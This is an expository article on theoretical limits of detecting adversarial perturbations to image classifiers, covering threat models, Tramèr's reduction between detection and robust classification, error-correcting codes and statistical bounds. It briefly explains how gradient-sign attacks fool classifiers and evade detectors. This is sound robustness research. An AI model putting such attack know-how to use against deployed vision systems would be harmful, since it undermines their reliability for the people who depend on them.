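# Theoretical limits on detecting adversarial perturbations in images

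## Adversarial images, detectors and what "impossible" can mean

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input, within stated limits, so that a model gives a wrong output. Most of the theory concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". The altered picture often looks the same to a person. Classifiers that label such pictures correctly have proved hard to build. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes how researchers therefore turned to building detectors, which looks easier because a detector may refuse to label a picture.

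Researchers have since proved several limits on what detectors can do. The proofs depend closely on how they define what the attacker may change, what counts as a mistake, and how much data and computing time the detector has.

### An image as a point in space

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as one or more whole numbers. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a study of detection by simplifying images, describes the common 8-bit format, in which a greyscale pixel takes one of 256 values, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour pixel has three such numbers, for red, green and blue. Writing all the numbers in a row gives a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each becomes a vector of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes,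 has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three numbers each, so each image becomes a vector of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide every value by 255 so that the numbers run from 0 to 1.

The distance between the original image and the altered one measures how much the attacker changed. Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, as in ordinary geometry. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance the attacker may move an image.

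A perturbation budget has to be read together with its metric. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change at once. If they all move the full 8 steps, the ℓ2 distance is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1, the full range, gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1 but is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget.

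*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a reason why such faint changes matter. It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker moves every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each change is small, but all of them push the total the same way, so with n numbers and weights of average size m, the total shifts by ε × m × n. For example, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a budget ε of 8/255, it moves by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by about 0.02.

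Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that the same recipe works on them if the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each input number increases the network's error. The budget can be tiny on large images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) reports an attack on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, that changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The change is even smaller in a well-known picture of a panda that a model takes for a gibbon. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the attacker altered the 32-bit numbers fed to the network by too little to change their 8-bit versions. Saving that picture as an 8-bit file would erase the attack, so it matters at what point the attacker gets access.

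### What the attacker may do and know

A threat model specifies such matters in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to produce any wrong label or a particular one. The capability is usually a perturbation budget. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most query the model and see its answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computing effort, on which several of the limits on detectors depend.

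Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

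An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the perturbation against it. A test that omits this attacker is weak evidence that a detector is robust. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies a coding rule that a study of one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness to someone who knows the defence. The detector in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) illustrates why. It computes one statistic from each image, and the paper concedes that an attacker can bring this statistic close to its value on clean images by minimising it while keeping the image misclassified. The attack then succeeds less often or needs a larger perturbation budget.

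Distance budgets are a simplification. Physical attacks use stickers, printed patches, clothing and projected light, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of such methods. Carlini and colleagues accept that ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets match real threats poorly, but defend their use, arguing that a system that fails under these narrow conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

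The word "wrong" is also ambiguous. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions in use. One compares the model's output on the altered image with its output on the original, one with the true label of the original, and one with the true label of the altered image. The definitions agree if the model labels the original correctly and the alteration does not change the true label. The third definition is closest to the idea of an error, but, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, labels for altered images are usually unavailable, so most work uses the label of the original.

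Keeping an image's original label after an attack can make the label wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. From this small trial, they estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacks within the ℓ∞ budget produce images that no longer fit their original label. A model could get a perfect score at such a budget only by giving those images incorrect labels.

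### How to score a detector

A classifier f gives every image x a label. A detector is a classifier with one more possible output, ⊥, which means "rejected". A false positive is a clean image that the detector rejects, and a false negative is a perturbed image that it accepts.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, combines these errors into single numbers. Draw a clean image x with true label y at random. The ordinary risk of f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y. The other two quantities bring in the attacker, where x′ stands for any image within distance ε of x, including x itself:

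- Robust risk is the probability that some x′ has f(x′) ≠ y.
- Robust risk with detection is the probability that f(x) ≠ y, or that some x′ has an f(x′) that is neither y nor ⊥.

Both definitions use the worst x′ for the particular f, so they already account for an adaptive attacker. Robust risk with detection is more lenient in one respect, because rejecting an altered image does not count as an error. Rejecting a clean image still does, since ⊥ is not the true label.

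If rejecting clean images did not count as an error, the problem would be trivial. A detector that rejects every image never accepts a mislabelled one, whatever the attacker or perturbation budget, but it is useless. When clean rejections count as errors, its risk is 1. Giving a rejection the same weight as a wrong label is a convention, and a clinic might well prefer the rejection, but any limit on detectors requires some penalty for rejecting clean images.

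Published tests often report separate error rates. Tramèr bounds the combined risk by adding the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the ordinary risk. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so the robust risk with detection is at most 44%. The sum can overestimate the risk because it counts some images twice and includes altered images that the detector accepts and labels correctly. It is an upper bound only if the false negative rate is measured under the worst possible attack.

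### A worked example on a line

Suppose that each image is a single number and that there are only two clean images, 0 in class A and 1 in class B, which are equally likely. A detector outputs A for numbers up to 0.2, outputs B for numbers from 0.8 upwards, and rejects everything in between. It labels both clean images correctly, so its ordinary risk is 0.

With a budget of 0.5, an attacker who starts at 0 can reach any point from −0.5 to 0.5. The detector outputs only A or ⊥ there, and neither is an error. An attacker who starts at 1 can get only B or ⊥, which are also not errors, so the robust risk with detection is 0.

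With a budget of 0.9, the attacker can move the A image to 0.9, where the detector outputs B, and the B image to 0.1, where it outputs A. Every clean image now has an allowed perturbation that the detector accepts and mislabels, so the robust risk with detection is 1.

A stricter detector that accepts only the exact points 0 and 1 withstands every budget below 1. At a budget of 1, the attacker can turn either clean image into the other, so a detector that labels both correctly, with A at 0 and B at 1, can be fooled on both. The lowest risk any detector can achieve is 1/2, by handling only one of the two images correctly. A plain classifier cannot get below that risk even at a budget of 0.5, because both clean images can be moved to 0.5, where any label is wrong for one of them. The option to reject therefore doubles the budget that the system can withstand. Tramèr proved that, leaving computing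 time aside, rejection can never increase this budget by more than a factor of two.

The strict detector works here because the clean images are known exactly. Real photographs vary endlessly, so a detector that accepts only known images would reject nearly every new clean one.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Detecting" a bad input can mean asking whether somebody altered it, whether it is unlike normal data, or whether the model gets it wrong. The answers come apart even for a classifier that knows only cats and dogs:

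| Image and output | Altered? | Unlike normal data? | Model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo that someone brightened slightly; output "dog" | Yes | No | No |
| Untouched photo of an airplane; output "dog" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Untouched photo of a half-hidden cat; output "dog" | No | No | Yes |
| Cat photo with an adversarial perturbation; output "dog" | Yes | Not to the eye | Yes |

The airplane example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025). They argue that common tests for unfamiliar data actually measure whether the model is uncertain or whether its internal features look unusual, and that a cat-or-dog model can be confident about an airplane that shares the features it relies on. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard score based on feature distance separated the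 dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance (0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

A detector that does well on one task may not do well on another. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods with better results on unfamiliar data did not necessarily catch more of a model's errors on familiar data. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022) compared methods from these separate fields, and a simple baseline, the model's own confidence in its top label, performed best overall.

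Robust risk with detection mainly measures whether the model is wrong. A system that could always tell altered images from clean ones would do well on it, because it could reject all the altered ones. But a system can also have a low robust risk with detection without detecting which images were altered, as long as it labels them correctly. So a proof that no system can tell altered images from clean ones does not by itself show that robust risk with detection must be high.

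### Who moves first

In the definitions above, the designer fixes the detector first, and the attacker then looks for the worst perturbation. Many experiments reverse this order by fixing an attack and building a detector that recognises it. In the example on the line, suppose the attacker has to announce in advance that 0 will become 0.9 and 1 will become 0.1. The designer can then block the attack completely by rejecting just those two values, even though the same attack always beat the simple detector.

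*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, for classifiers without a reject option, in which the best achievable score depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Half of the inputs belong to class −1 and are at 0. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. The defender can choose between two rules. One outputs +1 to the left of −1/2 and −1 elsewhere, and the other outputs +1 to the right of 1/2 and −1 elsewhere.

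If the defender commits to either rule, the attacker can make every input fail, so the risk is 1. If the defender tosses a coin between the rules for each input, the attacker has to guess which way to push the points at 0, and the risk falls to 3/4. If the attacker has to commit first and always pushes 0 to 1, the defender picks the rule that classifies those points correctly, and the risk is 1/2. If the attacker also tosses a coin, the risk returns to 3/4, and neither side gains from knowing the other's plan. Meunier and colleagues proved that, for classifiers under mild conditions, the order of moves does not affect the value of the game when both sides may randomise.

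Proving that a single attacker, fixed without seeing the detector, defeats every detector is a stronger negative result than proving that every detector has some weak spot. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, call such an attacker universal. They also require that the attacker can find the perturbations quickly, since a weak spot that nobody can find poses little danger.

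### Five things "impossible" can mean

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right method yet. Degwekar and colleagues distinguish five cases, because they separate robust classifiers that are slow to run from those that are slow to train. The same distinctions apply to detectors, with one addition from the theory of computation.

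That addition is the claim that no algorithm can do the job. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program answers it correctly on every input, however long the program runs. A problem can therefore be undecidable even if some program gets nearly all practical cases right. Any yes-or-no question about a single 8-bit image of fixed size is decidable, because there are finitely many such images (256 to the power 3,072 for CIFAR-10) and a table could in principle hold every answer. A problem can be undecidable only if its inputs have no size limit, as with computer programs.

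A statistical limit means that every detector must make errors, even one that knows the exact distribution of images and has unlimited time. This happens on the line at a budget of 1, where a perturbed A image is the same number as a clean B image. Because the limit applies to every function, it also applies to fast or well-trained ones.

A weaker claim is that a good detector exists but there are too few examples to identify it. For classifiers, Bubeck and colleagues gave evidence that limited data is not the main obstacle. They proved for a broad set of tasks that if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, given unlimited computing time.

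When computation is limited, "impossible" can mean that no efficient detector exists, or that one exists but no efficient procedure can find it. Degwekar and colleagues construct classification tasks with each kind of limit. In one task, the first bit of each input is its label, and the rest encodes the label again in a form that survives tampering but takes enormous computation to read. A classifier can label clean inputs by reading the first bit. If an attacker erases that bit, a computer with unlimited time can still recover the label, but a fast program does no better than guessing.

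The last sense of "impossible" is that nobody knows a good detector today. This describes the state of the art, so it can go out of date. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues wrote that the best defence for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy below 50% under small ℓ∞ perturbations. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues put the best figure at just over 70%. Most robust models score lower than that. Those that *VanillaBench* (2026) compared reached between 27% and 64% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

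Even a statistical proof holds only under its conditions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) concludes that the question in its title is ill-posed, because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and the metric. The limits can be calculated for distributions with a known mathematical form, but nobody knows the form for real photographs, so how far the limits apply to them is partly a matter of judgement.

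## Why detecting perturbed images is nearly as hard as classifying them

A limit on detectors can be derived without first describing what photographs look like. Tramèr proved that a method for detecting perturbed images can be turned into a method for labelling them correctly, and vice versa, though at a different perturbation budget and only if computing time is unlimited. Computer scientists call this kind of proof a reduction.

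Tramèr illustrates the result with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10 that are equivalent, apart from the computing time the two systems need. The first is that a classifier labels 90% of images correctly under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 4/255. The second is that a detector achieves 90% accuracy at 8/255, where rejecting a perturbed image counts as a success. At the time, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so experts would have doubted the first claim. They would have doubted the second less, because many researchers thought detection was easier.

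The equivalence consists of two theorems:

- Take any detector with ordinary risk α and robust risk with detection β at budget ε. An explicit construction turns it into a classifier with ordinary risk at most α and robust risk at most β at budget ε/2.
- Take any classifier with robust risk β at budget ε/2. An explicit construction turns it into a detector with ordinary risk at most β and robust risk with detection at most β at budget ε.

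### From a detector to a classifier

Let z be the image that the system receives, which may be clean or perturbed. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it outputs a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If the search finds none, output a random label.

Suppose the detector correctly handles a clean image x with true label y at budget ε. It then outputs y on x, and either y or ⊥ on every image within ε of x. Suppose also that an attacker moves x to some z at most ε/2 away.

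If the classifier stops at step 1, the detector accepted z. Since z is within ε of x, the label must be y. If the classifier stops at step 2, it found an accepted image w within ε/2 of z. The triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So w is within ε of x, and its label must be y too. The classifier never reaches step 3, because x lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The classifier therefore withstands a perturbation budget of ε/2 on every image where the detector withstands ε, which proves the bound on robust risk. The bound on ordinary risk follows because, in step 1, the classifier copies every correct label that the detector gives to a clean image.

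In the two-point example from the previous section, the clean images are at 0 (class A) and 1 (class B). The first detector accepts numbers up to 0.2 as A and numbers from 0.8 as B. It withstands a budget of 0.7 because an attacker cannot move either clean image into the other's zone. The classifier built from it should withstand half that budget, 0.35. Suppose an attacker moves the A image to 0.35. The detector rejects this number, so the classifier searches within 0.35 of it, from 0 to 0.7. The only numbers the detector accepts in that range are those up to 0.2, which are all labeled A. For an input of 0.5, the search would run from 0.15 to 0.85 and could return either label, but an attacker with a budget of 0.35 cannot reach 0.5 from either clean image.

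### From a classifier to a detector

The opposite construction also searches a ball of radius ε/2, but looks for disagreement:

1. Run the classifier on z and call its label c.
2. Search the images within ε/2 of z for one that the classifier labels differently. If there is one, output ⊥. If not, output c.

In effect, the detector rejects every image that lies too close to the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) had already proposed a baseline of this kind in *Playing it Safe*.

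For the proof, take a clean image x with true label y, and suppose the classifier outputs y on everything within ε/2 of x. These labels all agree, so the detector outputs y on x. Suppose an attacker could move x by at most ε to some z on which the detector outputs a wrong label c. The detector outputs c on z only if the classifier outputs c on everything within ε/2 of z. But the image halfway between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to label it both y and c, which is a contradiction. The detector therefore outputs y or ⊥ on every image within ε of x.

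On the line, the classifier that outputs A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards withstands a budget of 0.45. The detector built from it rejects any number within 0.45 of a number that the classifier labels differently, so it accepts only numbers below 0.05 as A and numbers from 0.95 upwards as B. With a budget of 0.9, an attacker can raise the A image no higher than 0.9 and lower the B image no lower than 0.1, and the detector rejects both.

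This detector handles a larger budget but is less accurate on clean images. Suppose we add a third clean image, at 0.3 in class A, and all three are equally likely. The classifier labels all three correctly, but the detector rejects the new one because 0.3 is within 0.45 of the boundary, so the detector's ordinary risk is 1/3. The theorem still holds because an attacker with a budget of 0.45 could push the new image over the boundary, so the classifier's robust risk already includes it.

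The detector labels a clean image correctly exactly when the classifier is right on every image within ε/2 of it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would give a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, but that detector would also fail on 21% of clean images, however well the original classifier does on them. The reverse construction, which builds a classifier from a detector, does not reduce clean accuracy in this way, because the classifier checks neighbouring images only after the detector has rejected the input.

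Any rule for rejecting inputs may involve some loss. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that a two-class problem has a trade-off between robustness and performance on unperturbed data, whatever region the designer chooses to reject.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Tramèr points out that the factor of two also appears in coding theory, the study of how to send messages over noisy channels. In a simple code, the sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages, or codewords, are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the result is not a codeword, so the receiver knows there was an error. If noise flips all three, one codeword becomes the other and the receiver cannot detect the error.

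Correcting the message is harder. The receiver picks the nearest codeword, so 010 becomes 000. This works after one flip, but two flips can turn 000 into 110, which is nearer to 111. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In general, if a code detects every pattern of up to k errors, any two codewords must differ in more than k places, so a message with at most k/2 errors is still closer to the original codeword than to any other.

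A clean image corresponds to a codeword, and a perturbed image to a corrupted message. The classifier searches for an accepted image, just as the receiver searches for a nearby codeword. But the receiver has a complete list of codewords, while the classifier has only a trained detector, which rejects some clean images and accepts many images that no one has ever photographed. The theorem therefore compares error rates, while the coding result holds for every codeword.

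A receiver can also correct small errors and only detect larger ones. If every two codewords differ in at least d places, the receiver can correct up to t errors and still detect up to s, as long as s is at least t and t + s is less than d. A similar compromise matters for images because robust risk with detection does not count rejecting a perturbed image as an error, however small the perturbation.

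In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object to counting every rejection of a perturbed image as a success. They tested a published detector called CCAT on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. It rejected under 2% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%, but for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected at least one version with a perturbation no larger than 0.02. A self-driving car that could not read a speed-limit sign after such a slight change would need constant help.

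They therefore require a correct label for every perturbation up to a fraction α of the budget ε, and allow rejection only for larger ones. For two-class problems, they prove that a classifier robust at (1 + α)ε/2 is enough to build such a detector. The detector rejects every input within δε of the classifier's decision boundary. Labelling the small perturbations correctly requires the classifier to be robust at (α + δ)ε, and withstanding the large ones requires robustness at (1 − δ)ε. Both equal (1 + α)ε/2 when δ is (1 − α)/2.

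Tramèr's theorem is the case α = 0, where detection with a budget of 8/255 requires a classifier robust at 4/255. The requirement rises to 5/255 if the system must correctly label perturbations up to 2/255, and to 8/255 if it must correctly label all of them. This matches the coding rule. When two clean images of different classes are (1 + α)ε apart, perturbing one by αε can produce the same image as perturbing the other by ε, and no system can treat that image correctly in both cases.

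Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) apply the idea directly in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*. Their system uses a family of error-correcting codes to repair mistakes in the classification process, and rejects an image when it cannot repair them. They too wanted to avoid rejecting weakly perturbed images that a classifier could still label.

### What the constructions cost

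Both constructions have to search a ball around the image they receive. For an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 4/255, each of the image's 3,072 numbers can take up to nine values, so the ball holds up to 9 to the power of 3,072 images. A program can use gradients to avoid trying every image, but when the underlying model is a neural network, this search is not guaranteed to succeed.

The proofs require the search to find a suitable nearby image whenever one exists. If the search fails, the constructed classifier misses the accepted image and outputs a random label, while the constructed detector misses the neighbour with a different label and accepts a perturbed image.

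Chen and colleagues nevertheless built a practical version of the detector. It uses projected gradient descent to search for a nearby image that the classifier labels differently, taking small steps along the gradient and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the ball. On CIFAR-10, they used ten steps and set the search radius so that the system would reject about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly. The resulting radius was about 1.4/255, much smaller than the 4/255 that the theorem prescribes for their budget of 8/255.

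They then attacked it with images designed to get the same wrong label both before and after the search. The robust risk with detection was 43%, compared with 50% for a similarly trained network that rejected images when its confidence was low. So an approximate search can be useful, but it falls far short of the full doubling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, also judge that the exact construction requires too much computation to deploy, and replace the search with a bound on how fast the network's output can change.

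Neither construction needs more training data, because each takes a trained model and changes only how it processes images at inference. If 50,000 examples are enough to train a detector that withstands perturbations of size ε, they are also enough for a classifier that withstands perturbations of size ε/2.

### Which limits carry over to detectors

The detector-to-classifier theorem turns limits on classifiers into limits on detectors. Suppose every classifier for some task, however slow, has robust risk at least β at budget r. Then every detector for that task has robust risk with detection at least β at budget 2r. If some detector did better at 2r, setting ε = 2r in the theorem would give a classifier with robust risk below β at r, which contradicts the assumption.

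Tramèr's paper gives the detector's budget here as half the classifier's, but the theorem supports only a budget twice the classifier's. The example on the line shows that half would be wrong, because every classifier there has robust risk at least 1/2 at a budget of 0.5, while the same limit applies to detectors only at a budget of 1.

The theorem also preserves ordinary risk, so limits that apply only to accurate classifiers carry over to detectors. Tramèr's example is a trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019. For certain tasks, every classifier with ordinary risk at most α has robust risk at least β at some ℓ∞ budget ε. Every detector with ordinary risk at most α therefore has robust risk with detection at least β at 2ε.

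The construction uses no extra examples, so limits on the data needed for robust classification also apply to detection. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a synthetic task with bell-shaped data, learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an ordinary one, however much computing power is available. A detector for that task also needs the larger number of examples if it must handle perturbations twice as large.

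The doubling can leave a limit on detectors with no practical importance. If the bound for classifiers starts at a budget where perturbed images are still easy to recognise, the bound for detectors may start at one where the attacker can change what a person sees in the picture. A detector might then do well at every budget that matters in practice.

### Why computational limits do not carry over

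The argument above fails for proofs that show only that a robust classifier takes too long to find or run. Suppose no fast classifier withstands perturbations of budget r, and a fast detector exists for 2r. The theorem turns this detector into a classifier that withstands r, but the classifier is slow, so it doesn't contradict the proof. Tramèr therefore excludes the cryptographic results of Bubeck and colleagues (2018) and Garg and colleagues (2020).

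Codes again show how detection could be computationally easier than classification. In a linear code, the codewords are the solutions of a known set of equations, so a computer can detect errors by quickly checking whether a received string satisfies them. But nobody knows a fast way to find the nearest codeword in a randomly chosen code. A classification task can be built from such a code by using the codewords as clean inputs and one bit of the message each encodes as its label. A detector can quickly check the equations and, if they hold, compute the label. But no fast method is known for recovering the label from a corrupted codeword, even with half as many errors as the detector must handle.

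No one knows whether classifying photographs resembles such a task. A proof that detectors can be efficiently converted into classifiers would settle the question, but Tramèr considers such a proof implausible, at least by this method.

### Would a slow robust classifier be a surprise?

Tramèr audited 14 published detectors and used the theorem to question most of them, because their reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any known. This argument is persuasive only if a robust classifier would be surprising even if it were slow.

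The mere existence of a robust detector would not be surprising. People generally label slightly perturbed photographs correctly, so most researchers already assume that robust classification is possible. By the classifier-to-detector theorem, if people could label 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under every attack at 8/255, a detector with a risk of at most 10% at 16/255 would exist. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, but they used images made to fool a network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower that figure.

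Engineers can't learn from human vision how to build a robust classifier, whereas the theorem converts a trained detector into an explicit classifier that could be run given enough time. The question is then whether a robust classifier is easy to build when running time is unlimited.

Tramèr offers evidence that extra computation does not make robust classification easier. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images generated during training, already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. Robust accuracy is lower on new images, which suggests a shortage of data more than of computation. The classifier built from a detector also uses its extra computation only after training, when an image arrives, so it should be weaker than one trained with unlimited computation.

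Bubeck and colleagues, however, proved that for a broad set of tasks, modest data is enough for robust learning if computation is unlimited. Tramèr replies that the tasks known to require unlimited computation are artificial. The human brain classifies natural images robustly, so some efficient process for doing so must exist. Robust vision therefore need not be slow, but a slow method could still be easier to discover than a fast one.

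More recent work tests whether extra computation after training makes models more robust. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI reasoning models more computation for reasoning, and the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. Perturbed images remained more effective. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that the images' success rate against one of the models in that study fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. In their own experiments, extra computation helped mainly models that were already robust. One 20-billion-parameter model gained little from it until they made its image encoder more robust.

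*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) reviews Croce and colleagues' 2022 evaluation of defences that adapt to each input. None of these defences beat fixed models under adaptive attacks, and all needed more computation to run. But the paper proves that computation after training can help in principle. It constructs a task in which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who computes further after seeing the input withstands attackers who defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The extra computation is only about the square root of what training takes. The task allows many valid answers to each input, so it is very different from image classification.

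Tramèr's case for doubting strong detectors therefore rests on experience with image models. That experience could change, but the theorems do not depend on it. The case is weaker for certified guarantees, because a computer with unlimited time could certify any robust classifier's answer by checking every image in the ball. A slow classifier with record certified accuracy would therefore not be surprising.

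In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) accept that detection can remain as difficult as robust classification when the attacker knows everything about the system. Their detector pairs an ordinary classifier with a second network and rejects an image when the second network assigns too little probability to the classifier's label. They train the second network to recover the original labels of perturbed images, which makes it a partly robust classifier, and they found that this training accounts for most of the improvement over older detectors.

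### Where the proofs need a distance

The detector-to-classifier proof relies on two properties that every metric has. First, distance must be the same in both directions, so that a search starting from the perturbed image can reach the clean one. Second, two steps of ε/2 must not add up to more than ε. Patch size, measured by the number of adjacent pixels covered, fails the second condition because a single patch of twice the size cannot cover two small patches in opposite corners.

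A similar problem arises when the attacker can choose between two kinds of perturbation, such as a large change to a few pixels or a faint change to all of them. Spending half the budget on each kind can produce an image that neither kind allows by itself. A detector that withstands both kinds might still accept and mislabel that image, and the classifier's search could find it. Tramèr lists a known trade-off between robustness to different kinds of perturbation among the limits that carry over to detectors, but the theorem does not cover this case directly.

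The classifier-to-detector proof also requires an image halfway between any two others. Tramèr states the theorem for an arbitrary metric, but not every metric guarantees such a midpoint. If pixels take only whole-number values and the ℓ∞ budget is a single step, half the budget permits no change. Every accurate classifier is then trivially robust at half a step, and the constructed detector never rejects anything, so it fails if a one-step change can fool the classifier. An even budget such as 8 steps avoids the problem, because the rounded midpoint is within 4 steps of both images.

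Ordinary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances on real-valued images always have midpoints, and Chen and colleagues restrict their version to distances of this kind. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies the construction to systems that learn from their test images. It states the requirements without a metric. Every allowed change must be reversible, and the set of allowed changes must split into equal smaller steps.

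Where these conditions fail, rejection may help by much more than a factor of two. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers an attacker who can move an image's internal features any distance, but only along randomly drawn directions. Classifying such inputs is provably hard without a reject option, but a system that may answer "don't know" is provably robust. Tramèr's construction offers no way to convert that system into a classifier, because an attack of unlimited distance has no radius to halve, and a defender who does not know which directions were drawn would have to search the entire space. A stricter rejection threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more natural inputs.

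## Statistical limits that hold for any detector

Tramèr's theorems compare detectors with classifiers but set no limit on how well either can perform. To find such a limit, researchers compare the distribution of clean images with the distribution of images that an attacker produces. If the two nearly coincide, no detector can reliably separate them.

### The total variation bound

Call the distribution of clean images P and the distribution of attacked images Q. Suppose for now that the attack is fixed, so the designer may know both. A detector rejects some set R of images. Its detection rate is Q(R), the share of attacked images that fall in R, and its false positive rate is P(R). The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set, so

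Q(R) − P(R) ≤ TV(P, Q).

A detector reaches this limit by rejecting exactly those images that are more probable under Q than under P. If there are finitely many images, the distance is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all of them. For example, suppose only four images exist:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (P) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Attacked (Q) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

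The best detector rejects images 3 and 4. It catches 70% of attacked images and rejects 30% of clean ones. The gap of 40 percentage points equals the total variation distance, 0.4. Random choices can't increase the gap, because a randomised detector's gap is an average of the gaps of fixed detectors.

The limit can be stricter at a particular false positive rate. If the designer tolerates only 5% false positives, the bound allows a detection rate of up to 45%, but the best detector reaches only 20%, by rejecting image 4 half the time.

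A large distance between two distributions does not guarantee a usable detector, because they can still be computationally indistinguishable, as a later section explains.

### When the attacker chooses the distribution

*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) proved a version of the bound for an attacker who can choose Q. The result concerns image provenance, the task of determining whether a camera or a particular AI generator produced an image. The attacker edits images from one source so that a verifier accepts them as coming from another, the target. The verifier gives each image a score from 0 to 1. Its robust gap is its average score on genuine target images minus the highest average score the attacker can get with permitted edits.

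The largest robust gap any verifier can achieve equals the total variation distance between the target distribution and the closest distribution the attacker can reach. Suppose the first row of the table is the target, the second row is the attacker's source, and an edit can turn any image into one with a neighbouring number. The attacker can then change the second row to 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which reduces the distance from 0.4 to 0.1. The best verifier accepts only image 1, so it accepts 40% of target images, and the attacker can get at most 30% of the source images accepted.

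The proof starts from the bound for a fixed attack. The attacker may choose edits at random, so any mixture of two reachable distributions is also reachable. As in the coin-tossing game described earlier, a minimax theorem then shows that a verifier fixed in advance can guarantee as large a gap as one designed after the attack is known.

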